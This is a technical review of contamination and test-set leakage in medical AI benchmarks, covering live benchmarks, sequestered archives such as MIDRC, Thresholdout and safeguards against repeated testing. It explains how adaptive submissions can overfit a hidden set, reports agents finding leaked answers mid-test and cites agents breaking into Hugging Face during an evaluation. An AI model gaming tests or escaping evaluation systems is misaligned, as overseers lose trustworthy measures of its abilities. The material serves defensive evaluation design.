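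In a comparison, having physicians write the questions cost $4,534 per 100 case reports, while using the two AI agents cost $222. Reviewers approved about 93% of the questions from each source. But three older or smaller models all solved 38.5% of the physicians' questions, compared with 5.5% of the AI agents' questions.

A model gets credit for a case only if it answers every question correctly. The best score was 35.7%. Cases average 4.69 questions, so a model that answered about 80% of individual questions correctly would reach that score if its errors were independent.

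The evidence on contamination comes from a pilot study of 200 cases from each of five half-year periods, from early 2023 to early 2025. GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on cases from before its cutoff and nearly 10 points lower on cases after it. Wang and colleagues skipped physician review in this pilot to save money, so faulty questions could have affected some periods more than others.

The samples were also small. With 200 cases behind each score, the difference between 45% and 35% has a margin of error of almost 10 points, so the true fall could be anywhere from nearly zero to almost 20 points. Choosing the highest of several earlier scores for the comparison would also exaggerate the fall. All-or-nothing scoring makes it look larger as well. Under the same assumption of independent errors, a fall from 45% to 35% corresponds to a drop from about 84% to 80% on individual questions.

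### Do the falls prove contamination?

Yan and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, attribute the falls to a mixture of contamination and outdated knowledge. Neither study measured how much each contributed, and both explanations leave out the possibility that the later cases were harder.

Scores can drift by a few points without any contamination. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes BRIE, which tests how well a system finds facts in hospital records. Its developers regenerated the test from 2026 admissions, two years later than the newest admissions in the original. The average share of facts found fell from 0.73 to 0.70. The developers call this stable, but the confidence intervals don't overlap, so the drop is probably real. Memorization is an unlikely cause because the answers are in the records that the system searches.

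LiveClin's monthly results also suggest that score changes may reflect the difficulty of the cases. All nine models on its private leaderboard scored 1.3–1.4 points higher in July 2025 than on the first edition, then lost 2.5–2.8 points in August. A change in difficulty would move all the models together like this, although the changes are oddly uniform for models whose scores ranged from 8% to 37%. The 32 score drops in LiveMedBench are also not independent evidence, because the models answered many of the same cases.

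Yan and colleagues tested whether the models lacked recent knowledge by giving six of them cases from January 2026, first without help and then with passages from a medical search system.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026 with retrieval | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 15.45% | 8.68% | 15.47% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.28% | 24.21% | 27.39% | 78% |
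| GLM-4.5 | 22.46% | 16.19% | 20.45% | 68% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 25.61% | 24.54% | 25.21% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.03% | 23.24% | 24.18% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.23% | 36.84% | 37.17% | 14% |

With retrieval, Qwen3-14B regained all of its lost score, which suggests it lacked knowledge it needed. But the researchers didn't test retrieval on the older cases. A small model may know less about both older and newer medicine, so retrieval might have raised its score on those cases just as much. Even a full recovery doesn't rule out contamination, since memorization could have raised the score on old cases while retrieval raised the score on new ones. Most of GPT-5.2's loss remained with retrieval, so harder new cases or memorization of old ones could still explain it.

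The January results also suggest that something besides contamination lowered scores. GLM-4.5 lost 6.3 points in January and Qwen3-14B lost 6.8, although no model lost more than 3.99 points across all its post-cutoff cases. Contamination can't explain why both models did worse in January than on their other post-cutoff cases, because all of these cases appeared after the cutoff. The difference could be due to chance, since LiveMedBench averages only about 75 cases a month, or to harder cases or newer medical knowledge.

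A stable score does not prove that a test is clean either. *Test of Time* (2025) had a language model write questions about research papers and found no decline in scores after the training cutoff for eight leading models over 26 months. It then had a language model rephrase coding and factual questions on which scores had declined after the cutoff, without changing the solutions, and the decline disappeared. LiveMedBench and LiveClin also use language models to rewrite their sources, so word-for-word memory is a less likely cause of the score declines on those tests.

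### A design that could separate the causes

The German exam study comes closest to a proper comparison. Three of its models have cutoffs between the spring and fall exams of 2024, so contamination should make their scores drop from spring to fall. On the second licensing exam, they lost 1.0, 2.8 and 3.4 points. Three control models with cutoffs in 2025, after both exams, lost 2.3, 2.6 and 3.8 points. The average loss was 2.4 points for the first group and 2.9 for the controls, so the drop probably came from a harder fall exam. The samples were too small to rule out a contamination effect of a few points.

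*FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings, compares tasks of similar difficulty from before and after the model's training cutoff. An agent using GPT-5 scored 61.8 on the earlier easy tasks and 61.6 on the later ones. Its score fell from 38.6 to 31.7 on medium tasks and rose from 18.2 to 22.5 on hard ones. The benchmark has only 40 tasks, so these differences have large margins of error, but the method is sound. Medical benchmarks could group cases by how many physicians or students answer them correctly. The German exam authority already has such data from 119,878 sittings.

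A fuller design would add unpublished cases, perhaps from a hospital, from the same months as the published ones. A model can have learned the medicine of those months without having seen these patients. The researchers would put both kinds of case through the same pipeline, with physicians who don't know the dates checking the questions. They would test a model whose cutoff falls between the early and late cases, plus a newer control model trained after all the published cases had appeared. These invented results show how to interpret the comparison:

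| Cases | Tested model, early → late | Control model, early → late | Extra fall in the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 45% → 35% | 50% → 43% | 3 points |
| Unpublished | 42% → 34% | 47% → 41% | 2 points |

In this example, the control model's score fell 7 points on published cases, which suggests that the late ones were harder. The tested model's score fell 3 points more than that. On unpublished cases, which the tested model can't have memorized, its score fell 2 points more than the control model's, probably because it lacked some knowledge. That leaves about 1 of the 3 points for contamination. The calculation assumes that a change in difficulty affects both models equally and that the control model gained as much from seeing the early cases as from seeing the late ones.

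Measuring an effect that small would take a very large study. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of cases, estimating the extra fall to within 3 points takes about 1,700 early and 1,700 late cases. With 200 of each, as in LiveClin's pilot, the margin of error is almost 9 points. Comparing published with unpublished cases to the same precision takes about 3,400 cases in each of the four groups. At LiveClin's rate of $23 per case, physician review alone would cost more than $300,000.

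### New conversations with physicians' grading criteria

Another way to get unseen test items is to create them, as physicians did with the 100 new questions for MedAgent-R1. OpenAI released a much larger set, HealthBench, in May 2025. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria from 262 physicians. The physicians mainly contributed the criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar benchmark built around Chinese clinical practice, language models generated most of HealthBench's conversations.

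The conversations were new when OpenAI released them, but the release made them and the criteria available for training. Five months later, *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) trained on material from the easier part of HealthBench and tested on the hard part. Its developers found few pairs in which both the conversation and the criteria were closely similar. But the criteria follow shared templates, so they describe the result as generalization to new prompts "within a common rubric framework".

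*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained models on 2,000 HealthBench conversations and kept 2,500 for testing. The split is legitimate, but anyone who builds on the resulting models should not test them on all of HealthBench. *Linking Knowledge to Care* turned part of HealthBench into another benchmark, ClinicalInquiryBench, so training on one can contaminate a test on the other.

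HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, is more realistic because it comes from physicians' own conversations with AI models. OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations. At least three physicians reviewed each task over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Replacing the tasks often would be expensive because they take so much expert time.

Developers can also fit a system to a public test without training on it. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a medical agent that scored 62.7% on HealthBench Professional, compared with 59.0% for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians. They tested many versions of the agent on the same benchmark while developing it. An early version scored 74.3% on kidney disease but only 24.3% on eye disease, so they added specialized branches for eye disease and two other fields where the agent had the most room to improve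 on the benchmark. The final score therefore doesn't show how well the agent would do on new conversations.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that their agent scored about 5 points higher when it was given the whole conversation instead of only the user's last message. That difference is larger than the biggest post-cutoff drop in LiveMedBench, so any comparison over time has to use exactly the same testing software.

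### New licensing exams

New licensing exams save researchers work because an exam authority has already written and checked the questions. The exam date is known, and students' results are often available. But authorities may reuse old questions, and commercial study platforms reproduce exam questions. The German questions are not openly available, but subscription services offer them under license. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) searched the web for Polish exam questions and found limited exposure for the general licensing exam and none for the specialist exams.

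The bigger problem is that leading models have almost no room left to improve on these exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models on 793 questions from Japan's 2019 and 2025 exams, and all scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.31% on the first German exam, missing about 26 of 3,747 questions. New exams can show that a model doesn't need memorized questions to score well, but they can barely distinguish the best models from one another. Open-ended questions leave more room for improvement. On the Polish exams, the models on average failed to answer expert-level questions in that format.

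### Rewriting old cases

*Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DyReMe, a system that generates new questions from old cases. DyReMe starts with a case whose diagnosis is known and looks up a similar disease. GPT-4.1 then adds a misleading detail that points to that disease, such as a patient's wrong self-diagnosis or a distracting medical history. It also inserts a false health rumor and rewrites the question in the style of a particular kind of patient. Another step checks the result and sends faulty questions back for revision.

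In the main comparison, GPT-5's diagnostic accuracy fell from 73.8% on the original cases to 67.7% on the rewritten ones. Zhang and colleagues present such falls as evidence that fixed benchmarks overestimate models' abilities. As with other altered questions, the fall combines the loss of remembered answers with added difficulty, which is deliberate here. With another rewriting method, Self-Evolving, GPT-5 scored 74.3%, slightly above its original score. If GPT-5 had relied heavily on remembered wording, that method would probably have lowered its score too.

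Rewriting is cheap and fast, and experts rated the new questions almost as high in quality as the originals (3.89 and 3.97 out of 5). But the diagnosis and many of the symptoms still come from public cases, so a model trained on the original may still reproduce its answer. Zhang and colleagues plan to refresh DyReMe every six months, but this won't remove the overlap unless they replace the underlying cases as well as the wording.

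| Method | Cost | Realism | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum cases (LiveMedBench) | Low, since AI does nearly all the work | Real questions, but text only, with forum replies as the reference standard | Earlier posts about the same patient |
| Case reports (LiveClin) | About $53,500 per update | Real patients with scans and lab results, but many rare diseases | Earlier abstracts or preprints |
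| New conversations (HealthBench and HealthBench Professional) | High, because of the physicians' time | Open-ended; mostly AI-generated in the first version, real in the second | Public conversations and criteria, already used for training or tuning |
| New licensing exams | Low for researchers | Exam questions with one right answer | Reused questions and study platforms |
| Rewritten cases (DyReMe) | Low | Everyday language, but artificial traps | Facts and diagnoses from public cases |

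### How quickly a live test set ages

New cases protect a test set only until the next models are trained, because their training data may include those cases. LiveClin's first edition was new to GPT-5, whose cutoff Yan and colleagues list as October 2024. But its case reports had all appeared by the end of June 2025, two months before the cutoff Yan and colleagues list for GPT-5.2. The next generation of models could therefore have trained on the case reports even before Wang and colleagues published the questions in February 2026.

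LiveMedBench adds cases every week, but its older cases stay in the overall score. If its first 2,756 cases were spread evenly over time, only about 370 came after GPT-5.2's listed cutoff. A model released today would at first have almost no post-cutoff cases to be tested on, and its developer might replace it before enough accumulated.

Publishing the questions and answers adds a more direct risk, that models will memorize them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and one test question, and had them continue the text. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote other questions and answers from the same test set, reproducing 85% of OpenBookQA, a general science benchmark, and 80% of the math benchmark GSM8K. When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced items, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four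 models. The result shows how much of a public test set a model can memorize, but not how fast contamination happens, because these benchmarks are years older than LiveClin.

Replacing test questions frequently limits the damage from contamination. LiveBench, a general benchmark, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, so the whole set is replaced in about six months (*Position*, 2026). Wang and colleagues plan to replace all of LiveClin every January and July. *From Small to Large* recommends that medical benchmarks combine dated releases with a private portion and report separate scores for questions newer than each model's training cutoff. It also suggests screening new questions before release by checking whether several models can reconstruct each question from its answer choices.

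An old edition can still be used to test any fixed model version that was finished before the edition's cases appeared. Maintainers should therefore keep the publication date of every case, so that testers can select the cases that are new to a given model.

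## Keeping a test set hidden through storage, testing and reuse

Private cases can stay unseen longer than published ones, but the model and the cases must be on one party's computers during every test, and every score gives the developer some information about the cases.

### Where the model meets the data

A hospital can run the model on its own computers. MedPerf, an open-source framework for this kind of federated testing, distributes a model to several hospitals and lets them evaluate it without sharing patient data, according to its website. The developer has to trust hospital staff not to copy the model. The hospital has to make sure the model's software doesn't send records out, which it can largely do by cutting off network access. Readers of the results have to trust that all the hospitals prepared and labeled their cases the same way.

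Federated testing also limits which scores the organizers can calculate. If each hospital reports how many answers the model got right and wrong, the organizers can calculate overall accuracy. To calculate one AUROC across all the hospitals, they need more detail, such as the model's risk score for every patient.

Alternatively, the developer can submit the model to an archive that holds sequestered data. The model usually arrives in a container, a package with all the software needed to run it. On Grand Challenge, a platform for medical AI competitions, containers can't access the internet. Participants normally can't see the logs their software produces, because the logs could reveal test data, according to Grand Challenge's *Making a Challenge Submission*. The platform now requires every competition to have at least one leaderboard for containers, according to its *Create your own Challenge*.

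Containers often fail for trivial reasons, and debugging them on hidden data would leak information. The DRAGON Challenge, a competition in processing clinical text, therefore has participants try their container on synthetic data first, according to its *Submission to the DRAGON leaderboard*.

The third option is to send the cases to a model on the company's servers, under a contract that forbids the company from keeping them.

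| Arrangement | What the developer must trust | What the data's owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Model goes to the hospital | The hospital won't copy the model, and it scores the answers correctly | The software can't send records out |
| Model goes to an archive | The archive won't copy the model, and it scores the answers correctly | The archive keeps the records safe and limits what developers learn |
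| Cases go to a hosted model | The hospital scores the answers correctly | The company deletes the cases and doesn't train on them |

The hosted arrangement protects the test set least, but hospitals often have no alternative because companies rarely hand over their most valuable models. A hospital can limit the damage by sending only a random half of its cases. If the company's next model scores much higher on that half than on the other, the cases may have leaked. With 500 cases in each half and an accuracy of about 80%, the gap would have to exceed about 5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The comparison exposes the other half too, so the method works only once.

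### How MIDRC separates open and hidden data

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) is a US archive of medical images that three professional societies in radiology and medical physics set up in August 2020 to support COVID-19 research. It publishes about 80% of its data and withholds about 20%, as Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2023) describe in *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC*.

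Kinahan reports in *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness* that by February 11, 2025, MIDRC had taken in 567,397 imaging studies, of which it had released 189,997 and 377,400 were pending. These two groups make up the total, so one of them must include the sequestered studies. If a fifth of all studies were sequestered, that would be about 113,000, but MIDRC may not have sorted all the pending studies yet. In an earlier check of 54,185 patients, 12,629 (23%) were in the sequestered part. According to MIDRC, by June 2026 the archive was moving from COVID-19 to cancer and other chronic diseases and still reserved part of the incoming data for testing.

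MIDRC sorts each new batch of data in three steps:

1. It compares patient ID numbers with those in earlier batches. New images of a known patient go wherever the patient's older images are, which gives a patient-level split.
2. It divides the other patients into groups, or strata, that share the same hospital, type of image, COVID-19 status, race, age group, sex and ethnicity.
3. Within each stratum, it assigns about 80% of patients at random to the open part and 20% to the sequestered part.

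Baughan and colleagues tried this 2,000 times on a sample of 5,000 patients, without using hospital as a variable. For most demographic groups, the open part matched the full sample significantly better than it did after a simple random split. The match was no better for very small groups, such as the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients. The variables allowed 9,072 possible strata for only 5,000 patients, so many strata must have had too few people to split 80 to 20.

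MIDRC divides each hospital's patients between the two parts. Balanced parts make for a fair comparison, but they don't show how a model would perform at a new hospital. FDA's draft guidance generally recommends that test data come from different sites than the training data.

### Drawing test sets from the hidden part

MIDRC tests a model on a sample of its sequestered data, chosen to fit the model's purpose and the patients it is meant for. This approach is called task-based sampling. The user specifies the pool of eligible patients, the desired mix, and how far the share of any subgroup may deviate from it.

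Baughan, Whitney and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Based Sampling of Patient Data for Rigorous Machine Learning/AI Performance Assessment*, demonstrated this on more than 4,000 patients from the open part, using a population profile from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Allowing deviations of up to 5% produced a sample of 542 patients that differed from the profile by 1.0% on average. Allowing up to 10% produced a sample of 870 patients, with an average difference of 2.1%. The closer match leaves fewer patients, which makes accuracy estimates less precise. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points with 542 patients and 2.7 with 870.

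A developer may come back with an improved model and get a new sample that overlaps with the old one. MIDRC researchers have proposed tracking this overlap with the load factor, the average number of test samples that each image has been in:

load factor = (total number of images in all samples, counting repeats) / (number of images in the sequestered part)

If MIDRC drew 20 random samples of 500 from 5,000 images, the load factor would be 2, meaning each image would be used twice on average. Any two samples would share about 50 images, and about 12% of the images would still be unused. Some images may be used much more than average. If few older Asian patients are available and every sample has to include some, their images will be overused first. An archive should therefore also track its most-used images.

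When the researchers tested a predictor of COVID-19 severity, its AUROC varied less between samples as the load factor rose, and the variation was still low at load factors well above 1. Larger samples raise the load factor and also make scores steadier, so this result doesn't show that heavy reuse is safe. A developer who adapts a model after each result could still fit it to the hidden images.

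MIDRC limits this risk by returning only summary scores, not results for individual cases. The developer submits a finished model for a specific task, and MIDRC runs it in an isolated environment. The developer can then use the scores in an FDA submission.

### A competition with hidden cases

*MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with similar safeguards, in which models rated the severity of COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Participants trained their models on 2,079 public X-rays and any other data they had. The organizers took another 197 X-rays for validation and 814 for the final test from data that MIDRC had not yet released.

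During the validation phase, participants submitted containers and saw their scores on a leaderboard. In the final phase, each participant could submit up to three models and learned the results only after the competition ended. Anyone who had helped organize the competition, seen test data early or labeled test cases could not compete for the prizes.

This design gives developers feedback without letting them tune their models to the final test. Selection can still inflate scores a little because only each participant's best model counted. If a participant's three models were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be about 0.85 standard errors too high on average. MIDRC reserves cases like these only until the competition ends, so they serve as a hidden test set for a short time before other researchers can use the images.

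### How repeated testing leaks a hidden set

A developer can overfit to a test without seeing a single case. Suppose 50 variants of a model all have a true accuracy of 80% and take a test with 500 cases. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring variant will therefore get about 84%, although it is no better than the others. The table shows how far the top score exceeds the mean, on average, for other numbers of variants and cases.

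| Variants tested | 500 cases | 2,000 cases | 8,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 points | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Real variants of one model make many of the same errors, which reduces the effect. If their scores correlate at 0.75, the excess halves to about 2 points for 50 variants and 500 cases.

A developer who uses each score to design the next submission can gain much more. For example, a developer could submit 101 programs that each give arbitrary but fixed answers to a test of 500 yes/no cases. About half of the programs will score above 50% by luck. Using only the overall scores, the developer reverses the answers of the rest and combines all 101 programs by majority vote. The combined program will score about 64% on the hidden set, although its answers have no medical basis and it would score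 50% on new patients.

Rounding makes this harder. If the organizers rounded every score to the nearest 5 points, about three quarters of the random programs would get exactly 50%, so the developer would learn very little from them. Limiting submissions also helps, but the limit should apply to the total. The National Cancer Institute's *Validate and test your DICOM de-identification algorithms using MIDI benchmark* lets each team submit once a day to a test of software that removes patients' identities from images. This prevents bursts, but a team could still submit 365 times a year.

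Few developers would exploit a test on purpose. Results from public Kaggle competitions suggest that reusing a test set is unlikely to cause substantial overfitting in ordinary machine-learning work. But medical test sets are often small, and a company may want to test every product update on the same set for years.

### Thresholdout

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a method for safely reusing a hidden test set, which Hardt developed with Cynthia Dwork and others. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the hidden set with its score on data the developer already has, and reveals information about the hidden set only when the two scores differ substantially.

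The organizers choose a threshold *T*, a noise level *σ* and a budget *B*, the number of times the algorithm may reveal a hidden score. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is centered on zero and has a scale equal to the average size of the noise. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Add noise with scale 2*σ* to *T*, so that the developer can't work out the exact threshold.
2. For each model submitted, calculate its score on the developer's data and on the hidden set.
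3. Draw new noise with scale 4*σ* and add it to the noisy threshold.
4. If the difference between the two scores is no larger than this, return the score on the developer's data.
5. Otherwise, return the hidden score plus noise with scale *σ*, reduce *B* by 1, and draw new noise for the threshold.
6. Stop answering when *B* reaches 0.

Suppose *T* is 4 points and *σ* is 0.5. If a model scores 83% on the developer's data and 81% on the hidden set, the developer will usually get back 83%, which they already knew. If the scores are 90% and 80%, the developer will almost always get back a number close to 80%. The developer then learns that the model has overfitted, and the budget shrinks by 1.

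The protection makes the reported score less exact. The first developer's reported score, for example, was 2 points above the true hidden score. A separate development set works better than the training data for comparison, because a model that has memorized its training data will score almost 100% on it, and nearly every submission would then use up some of the budget.

Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018) studied Thresholdout for medical AI in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*. They simulated developers who keep modifying a model after its release and test each version on the same data. Reusing the test data without Thresholdout led to overfitting even when the developer received only one overall score. Thresholdout substantially reduced the overfitting but made the reported scores slightly less certain. The researchers also extended some of the method's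 mathematical guarantees to the AUROC, which medical studies use more often than accuracy. The benefit in practice depends on how closely real developers behave like the simulated ones.

### Approving a series of updates

A regulator or hospital often needs to know only whether an update is acceptable, for example whether it is at least as accurate as the current version. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats each approval decision as a hypothesis test. Its method limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable update in the whole series and is designed for the small test sets common in medicine.

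A developer chooses each update after seeing the previous result, which multiplies the number of possible tests. If the only feedback is "approved" or "rejected", one first update can lead to two different second updates, four different third ones, and so on. A series of 10 updates therefore has 1,023 possible tests (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512). Earlier methods used a Bonferroni correction, which would divide an allowed error rate of 5% by 1,023 if applied to every possible test. Each update would then need a p-value below 0.00005, and few real improvements would reach that on a small test set.

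Feng and colleagues use sequentially rejective graphical procedures, which can transfer an approved update's share of the allowed error to later updates. In a simple case, five updates are fixed in advance and each starts with 1%. If the first passes, its 1% goes to the second, which can then pass with a p-value below 2%. If the second also passes, the third can use 3%. An update that fails uses up its share. Feng and colleagues extend this idea to the branching series, where the developer's choices depend on earlier results.

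Thresholdout returns an approximate score, while sequential testing limits wrong approvals of updates. An approved update's score on the reused test set can still be too high, so a company should measure the update's accuracy on new cases before advertising that figure.

### Agents that find the answers during the test

All these safeguards depend on the model being unable to look up the answers. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested whether this holds for AI agents that search the web over many steps before answering. Its main experiments ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that records every search and page visit, on 6,803 questions from six benchmarks. One of the six was a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a very difficult general benchmark.

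The researchers distinguished three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the search results include a web address associated with a benchmark or exam site. In the next, the agent opens a page that has the question's text but not the answer. In the most serious, the page has both the question and the correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged whether a page revealed the answer. On 160 questions that people had also checked, it found 83% of the answer leaks and had no false positives.

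The last column of the table is the agent's overall accuracy with search on minus its accuracy on questions with no answer leak. This difference is a rough estimate of inflation, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% | 0.2 points |
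| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 0.2 points |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% | 2.4 points |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.3 points |
| HLE subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 1.5 points |
| MedBullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% | 0.4 points |

The paper reports inflation of up to 4%, with the largest effect on the HLE questions. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its 20.8% on questions without a suspicious web address. But the agent found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, so those answers can't have added more than 2 points to its score. The address check is also crude, because it flags any address containing a word such as "test" or "question". On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on the flagged questions than on the others.

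The evidence that agents use the answers they find is stronger. On MedMCQA, the agent had the right answer 19% of the time just before finding a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later. The 19% figure is low partly because the researchers counted a missing answer as wrong. The inflation estimates in the table assume that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, also opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so a high leakage rate doesn't necessarily inflate scores much on easy benchmarks.

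Valyu Deep Research, which seems to draw on curated sources, found no MedQA answers, but 65 of 100 PubMedQA questions leaked, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 78%). Valyu can search PubMed, where those questions come from. Restricting an agent to reputable sources therefore doesn't prevent leaks when the test comes from one of those sources.

The study compared agents with search on and off, but it didn't test them with the leaking sites blocked, so the effect of blocking is unknown. Turning search off isn't a substitute for blocking, because it also removes legitimate medical information. A better experiment would run the same agent with open search, with known benchmark and exam sites blocked, and with search limited to a fixed collection of documents that organizers have checked for test items. The researchers recommend this kind of closed collection and full records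 of each agent's searches.

Hidden hospital cases carry another risk, because an agent that pastes part of a case into a search engine sends it to another company. Agents may also attack the systems around a test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), which classifies contamination by the safeguard it defeats, cites OpenAI's account of its agents breaking into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Answer keys and scoring programs should therefore be on computers that the tested model can't reach.

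### Marker strings and planted items

A marker string, often called a canary, is a long random code that test builders put in every file of a test set. Developers can search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. Testers can also give a model the first half of the code and see whether it produces the rest. A model is very unlikely to produce 16 random hexadecimal digits by chance, so a correct completion is strong evidence that it trained on something containing the code.

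A match for a test set's identifying code doesn't prove that the model saw the questions, because the match could come from a web page that quotes the code without any test items. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the model didn't see them, because people often drop the code when they copy a question. The code also can't keep questions out of training data unless developers choose to filter for it. For a private test set, giving each authorized copy a different code is more useful. If one turns up online or in a model's output, the owner knows which copy leaked.

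Planted items test more directly whether a model has learned from a test set. DyePack, a method from 2025, adds questions with unusual trigger phrases to the test set and assigns each trigger a random answer. A model trained on the test set may learn to give that answer whenever the trigger appears. The tester needs only the model's answers, so the method also works on closed models.

Because the answers are random, the tester can calculate the false-alarm rate exactly. With eight triggers and four possible answers, a clean model has a one-in-four chance of matching each trigger. The chance that it matches at least seven is

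(8 × 3 + 1) / 4⁸ = 25 / 65,536, or about 0.04%

Planted items need extra care in medical tests, because a leaked item with a wrong drug dose could teach a model something dangerous. Invented subjects, such as the fictional organ that Griot and colleagues used, would be safer. Test builders also have to leave planted items out of the score. Like marker strings, planted items work only if they are copied, so someone who rewrites the real questions and drops the planted ones will escape detection.

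### Access logs and retirement

An access log should record who opened or copied the cases, which models ran on them, and what feedback each developer received. It should include failed and abandoned runs, since a developer can learn from those too. The people who keep the log can use it to trace leaks and count how many model variants each developer has tested. They shouldn't work for any of the developers.

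Before they see any results, the owners should decide when to retire the set. They could use the table above to set a maximum number of submissions. For example, if differences of less than 2 points don't matter to the hospital, 2,000 cases are enough to test roughly 50 variants from one developer, even if the variants' errors are independent. If a leak of cases or answers is confirmed, the owners should immediately stop using the set for hidden testing.

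Replacement sets are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, so the owners should run a few control models on both to measure the difference. The control models' developers should never have received feedback on the old set, because models overfitted to the old cases would also score lower on the new ones.

If it doesn't compromise patients' privacy, the owners can publish retired cases so that others can check the answers for mistakes, much as maintainers of live benchmarks release old editions. Otherwise, the hospital can use the cases for internal training and debugging.

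### What a test report should disclose

Readers can judge a score only if they know how the testers handled the data. A report should give:

- the version of the test set, the number of patients and cases, and the dates and hospitals they came from;
- the exact version of the model, its release date, and any access it had to the web or other tools, including which sites the testers blocked;
- where the test ran, who could see the cases and the answers, and the contract terms if the model was hosted;
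- how many variants the developer submitted, how often others had used the set, and how much this test overlapped with earlier ones;
- what feedback the developer received between submissions, and any rounding, added noise or statistical correction;
- the results of contamination checks, including negative ones, and how much contamination those checks could have detected;
- any cases removed after the first run, with the reason and the score before the removal;
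- financial or personal ties between the developer and the people who built, ran or scored the test.

Testers can report most of this in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "We tested version 4.2 once, in March, on 1,200 patients from three hospitals, all admitted after the model's release. The model ran on our computers without internet access. Its developer had submitted six earlier versions for the same test and received only a pass or fail for each. We removed no cases." Readers can allow for some selection in the final accuracy only if they know about the six earlier versions.
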